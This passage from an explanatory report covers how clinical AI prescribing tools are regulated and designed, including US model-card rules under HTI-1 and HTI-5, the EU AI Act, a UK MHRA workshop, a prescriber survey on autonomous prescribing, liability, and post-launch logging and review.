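### What US health record software must disclose

A separate set of rules covers health record systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Medicare pays less to hospitals that don't use certified systems, so hospitals have a strong reason to buy them.

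HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what an earlier rule required of these systems by the end of 2024. Users had to be able to find each predictive tool's developer, funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. The information had to be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

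ONC has removed the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5. The rule came out on October 28, 2026, and its changes to decision support take effect on December 28, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers of predictive tools will also no longer have to meet the certification programme's risk management requirements for those tools.

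Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI products themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

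Model cards are worth keeping even if doctors rarely use them at the bedside. A doctor on a ward round has no time to read about training data, but the committee that chooses the software needs that information before buying it. Many of the prescribers interviewed about the antidepressant prototype also wanted to decide once whether to trust a tool, and a model card suits that kind of decision.

Model cards describe a model as a whole, so removing them doesn't change what a display should show about one patient. It also doesn't change the FDA's test, under which any developer who wants to avoid device status must provide much of the same information. Hospitals can require the rest by contract. For the kidney-injury model, a contract could require the developer to disclose where the training patients came from, how well the model performs in each department and what changes with every update.

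### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Under EU device law, software that informs treatment decisions usually does. The Act's most relevant articles for a display are:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** Developers must design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
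- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.
- **Explanation (Article 86).** People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right in Article 86 applies to uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, which includes emergency patient triage but not prescribing advice in general. The invented patient therefore probably couldn't use it to demand reasons for an antibiotic recommendation. Articles 13 and 14 don't require a specific explanation method such as SHAP. A hospital could meet them with a clear estimate, dated inputs and well-trained staff, as long as clinicians can interpret the output and overrule it.

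As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest. The duties therefore do not yet apply to prescribing displays in December 2026. A team planning a European launch should check the current consolidated text for the start date and the products covered.

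### The UK's AI Airlock simulation

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In its AI Airlock programme, the agency and companies use real products to explore regulatory problems. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a virtual workshop on March 18, 2025, with participants from the NHS, government, universities and industry. The report isn't formal policy, but it shows what people close to the regulator were concerned about.

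The participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts facts from the patient's record, and another matches them with treatments using guidelines, trials and lists of approved drugs. In small groups, participants considered three ways to explain a recommendation: a written statement of how the system works, a flowchart of the steps it took, and charts of the most influential inputs.

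They wanted the statements to follow a standard template, perhaps one endorsed by the regulator, to make products easier to compare. For the flowchart, they agreed that the system must make any missing data sources clear. They also worried that a system that reads only the health record would miss the patient's preferences and social circumstances, which doctors often learn in conversation.

Participants had the most doubts about the charts. They noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining, and that statistically important factors may not match clinical reasoning. They thought it would be useful to compare several methods and to check whether clinicians find the explanations plausible. Those checks could catch some mistakes, but neither shows that an explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its recommendation.

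The workshop produced opinions rather than measurements. Its report doesn't give the number of participants or how many supported each view, and nobody used OncoFlow to treat a patient during the session. The recommendation to test explanations carefully with their users is therefore more useful to a designer than any apparent preference for a format.

### Should explanations be compulsory?

People who oppose a general requirement to explain AI recommendations point out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although researchers still disagree about how. These opponents argue that regulators should likewise judge software by whether patients do better. LaRocco and colleagues discuss this objection and add a comparison with self-driving cars, which regulators have mostly controlled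 by limiting where the cars operate and investigating incidents.

Opponents also argue that requiring explanations could do harm. A company could comply by adding a persuasive paragraph that has little to do with the model's calculation. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made advice more influential without clearly protecting clinicians when the advice was wrong.

Supporters reply that a trial measures average results, while a prescriber has to notice when the advice is wrong for one patient. If the software used a two-day-old creatinine result, its good performance in a trial wouldn't protect a patient whose kidneys have failed since. Doctors also have to answer to patients. "The computer recommended it" is a poor answer to a patient who asks why they are getting a drug that might harm their kidneys, and it gives them no reasoning to dispute.

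The comparison with drugs is also limited because software can change with an update or receive different data at each site, while a lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital. A trial of last year's version may provide little evidence about how this year's version performs.

The opponents' best reply is that most of these benefits don't require an account of the model's reasoning. A pharmacist can catch the old creatinine result if the screen shows it with its date. A doctor can use the infection and the trial evidence to tell the patient why both antibiotics are necessary, without mentioning SHAP. Frequent updates are a reason to test the software more often, and explanations can't replace those tests.

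Supporters can answer that inputs alone don't always reveal a bad inference. The model in the earlier example used the ward as a sign of severe illness. A list of 57 inputs might include the ward without showing that it dominated the estimate, so a pharmacist would have no reason to discount the result.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many errors a faithful explanation helps clinicians catch that they would miss if they saw only the inputs with their dates and the known limitations. The four-group simulation described earlier could measure this. Until someone runs it, the case for requiring developers to disclose inputs, omissions and test results is stronger than the case for requiring an attribution chart with every recommendation.

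### When an AI prescribes without sign-off

An explanation can prevent an error if a clinician approves each prescription. When the software prescribes on its own, the patient may have taken the drug before anyone reads the explanation, so the software needs a reliable way to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. It also needs to keep a record that an auditor can use to reconstruct each decision.

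Utah's pilot with Doctronic covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to LaRocco and colleagues. A practitioner still authorises every request in the first phase, although they describe the pilot as allowing AI to prescribe without clinician oversight.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians disagreed with 9% of those recommendations, or about six in every 100 requests. Some of the disagreements may have been over minor points. But if the same recommendations took effect without physician review, the disputed renewals would go ahead unless another safeguard stopped them.

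A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a legal prescriber. Software that issues prescriptions replaces a clinician's judgement, so it would fail the FDA's third criterion for non-device software and count as a device. LaRocco and colleagues reported in 2026 that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. They found only one published prospective trial, which tested a system that prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of stem-cell transplants. Physicians in that trial could veto the system's decisions.

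### What 136 prescribers wanted

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians with the authority to prescribe: 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. They asked whether AI should prescribe without a clinician's approval. These were the shares in favour:

| Type of prescription | Patients without complex conditions | Patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
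| Renewal of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Renewal of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low or high risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Even for the simplest renewals, fewer than one in four respondents favoured autonomous prescribing. About two-thirds (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe unless it used well-calibrated estimates of its own confidence to pass low-confidence cases to a clinician. People who opposed all autonomous prescribing could also have chosen this answer, because the options didn't include "I would not permit it at all", so the figure doesn't show how many would permit it with this safeguard.

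The researchers also asked what a clinician should see when the AI declines to make a recommendation. They considered two scenarios, one where the evidence didn't clearly favour any of several acceptable drugs and one where the training data contained few patients like the one being treated.

| Preferred display | Evidence leaves the choice open | Few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with the AI's relative confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
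| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The difference supports using separate screens for the two situations. For an open choice, the software can list the drugs with their main advantages and side effects. For an unfamiliar patient, the safer default is to withhold the recommendation, explain why and show the clinical data. A ranked list could look well founded even though the model had little basis for it. Since more than a third still wanted to see the options for such a patient, a designer could test a version that shows them only on request, with a clear warning.

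### Who is responsible for an error

The survey described a serious drug reaction after an AI prescribed a new drug. Clinicians rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient. In some versions, the AI acted without alerting anyone. In others, it reported its confidence and asked for a review, and the clinician agreed with the prescription.

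In every version, respondents held the organisations more responsible, on average, than the individuals. But the average for individuals combined the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was always the lowest, so the comparison doesn't show that respondents held any organisation more responsible than the clinician.

When the clinician had reviewed and approved the prescription, respondents assigned that clinician 0.16 points less responsibility on a five-point scale if the AI's confidence was high than if it was low. This makes some sense, since a low-confidence warning gives a clinician more reason to check. But such a small difference is a poor basis for dividing liability, and the AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

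LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the AI's uncertainty. The survey doesn't isolate that effect, because in the versions where the AI disclosed its confidence, the clinician had also reviewed the case and agreed. Respondents may have assigned responsibility based on the clinician's approval, not the information on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that they tested transparency only indirectly. Most respondents also came from one university hospital system, and the sample included no pharmacists.

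The researchers suggest that responsibility should depend on the source of the uncertainty. The clinician would be responsible for a choice between reasonable drugs, and the developer for a system that went beyond what it had learned. This is a sensible starting point for a contract, but it leaves out the hospital. If the hospital's record system supplied an outdated creatinine result, the model might still have been well calibrated, and the clinician might have had no way to notice the problem.

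A contract can assign responsibilities in advance. The developer could be responsible for the model, the faithfulness of its explanations and notice of updates. The hospital could be responsible for supplying current data, training staff and giving them enough time to review advice. The clinician would then be responsible for judging the information that was available. The contract can't settle what a patient may claim in court, so the hospital should also take legal advice on local liability rules.

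One survey respondent wrote that clinicians who take on liability "should be compensated". By the same reasoning, a hospital that holds doctors responsible for checking the AI's advice could give them more time to do it, since 20 seconds may not be enough.

### What to record and review after launch

A hospital can investigate an error only if it knows what the clinician saw. For the invented patient, the log could contain:

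| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Prediction model, SHAP settings and reference patients, language model and prompt, screen layout |
| What appeared | 35%, both reasons, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL at 06:10, the sentence about cefepime |
| What the clinician opened | Creatinine chart, but not the trial report |
| Action | Ordered the blood test and continued both antibiotics |
| Reason for overriding advice | "Infection needs this antibiotic" |
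| Report of a wrong explanation | "Piperacillin-tazobactam stopped yesterday" |
| Outcome | Creatinine results over the next seven days |

The software should save the exact text and numbers shown on the screen, because running the explanation again later might produce different reasons. Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, these systems will have to log events automatically, and organisations using them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A patient may complain later than that, so a hospital will often want to keep the logs longer.

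Clinicians should be able to give an optional reason for overriding advice with one tap. Reviewers also need to examine advice that clinicians accepted, because wrong advice that nobody questioned won't appear in an override log. Each month, a pharmacist and a doctor could review random samples of overridden and accepted advice. If they find no harmful errors among 60 accepted recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so one month without such errors isn't enough to prove the system is safe.

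If override rates fall from 30% to 20% after an update, the advice may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading it. Comparing the reviewed samples from before and after the update can help show which happened. The team should also repeat its calibration and faithfulness tests after every change to the model, its input data or the explanation method.

Clinicians need a button for reporting a wrong explanation without rejecting the advice, since a good recommendation can come with a false reason. HTI-5 keeps a requirement for certified systems to support feedback on evidence-based tools, according to the National Law Review, but a hospital that wants feedback support for predictive tools should put it in the contract.

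Someone has to find what caused each reported problem. If the screen lists piperacillin-tazobactam after the doctor has stopped it, the fault probably lies in the feed of drug orders, so changing the chart or retraining the model wouldn't correct it. A named person should have the authority to switch off the explanation, or the whole system, while the team makes repairs. The team can search the log for other patients whose screens listed a stopped drug, so pharmacists can check their orders the same day.
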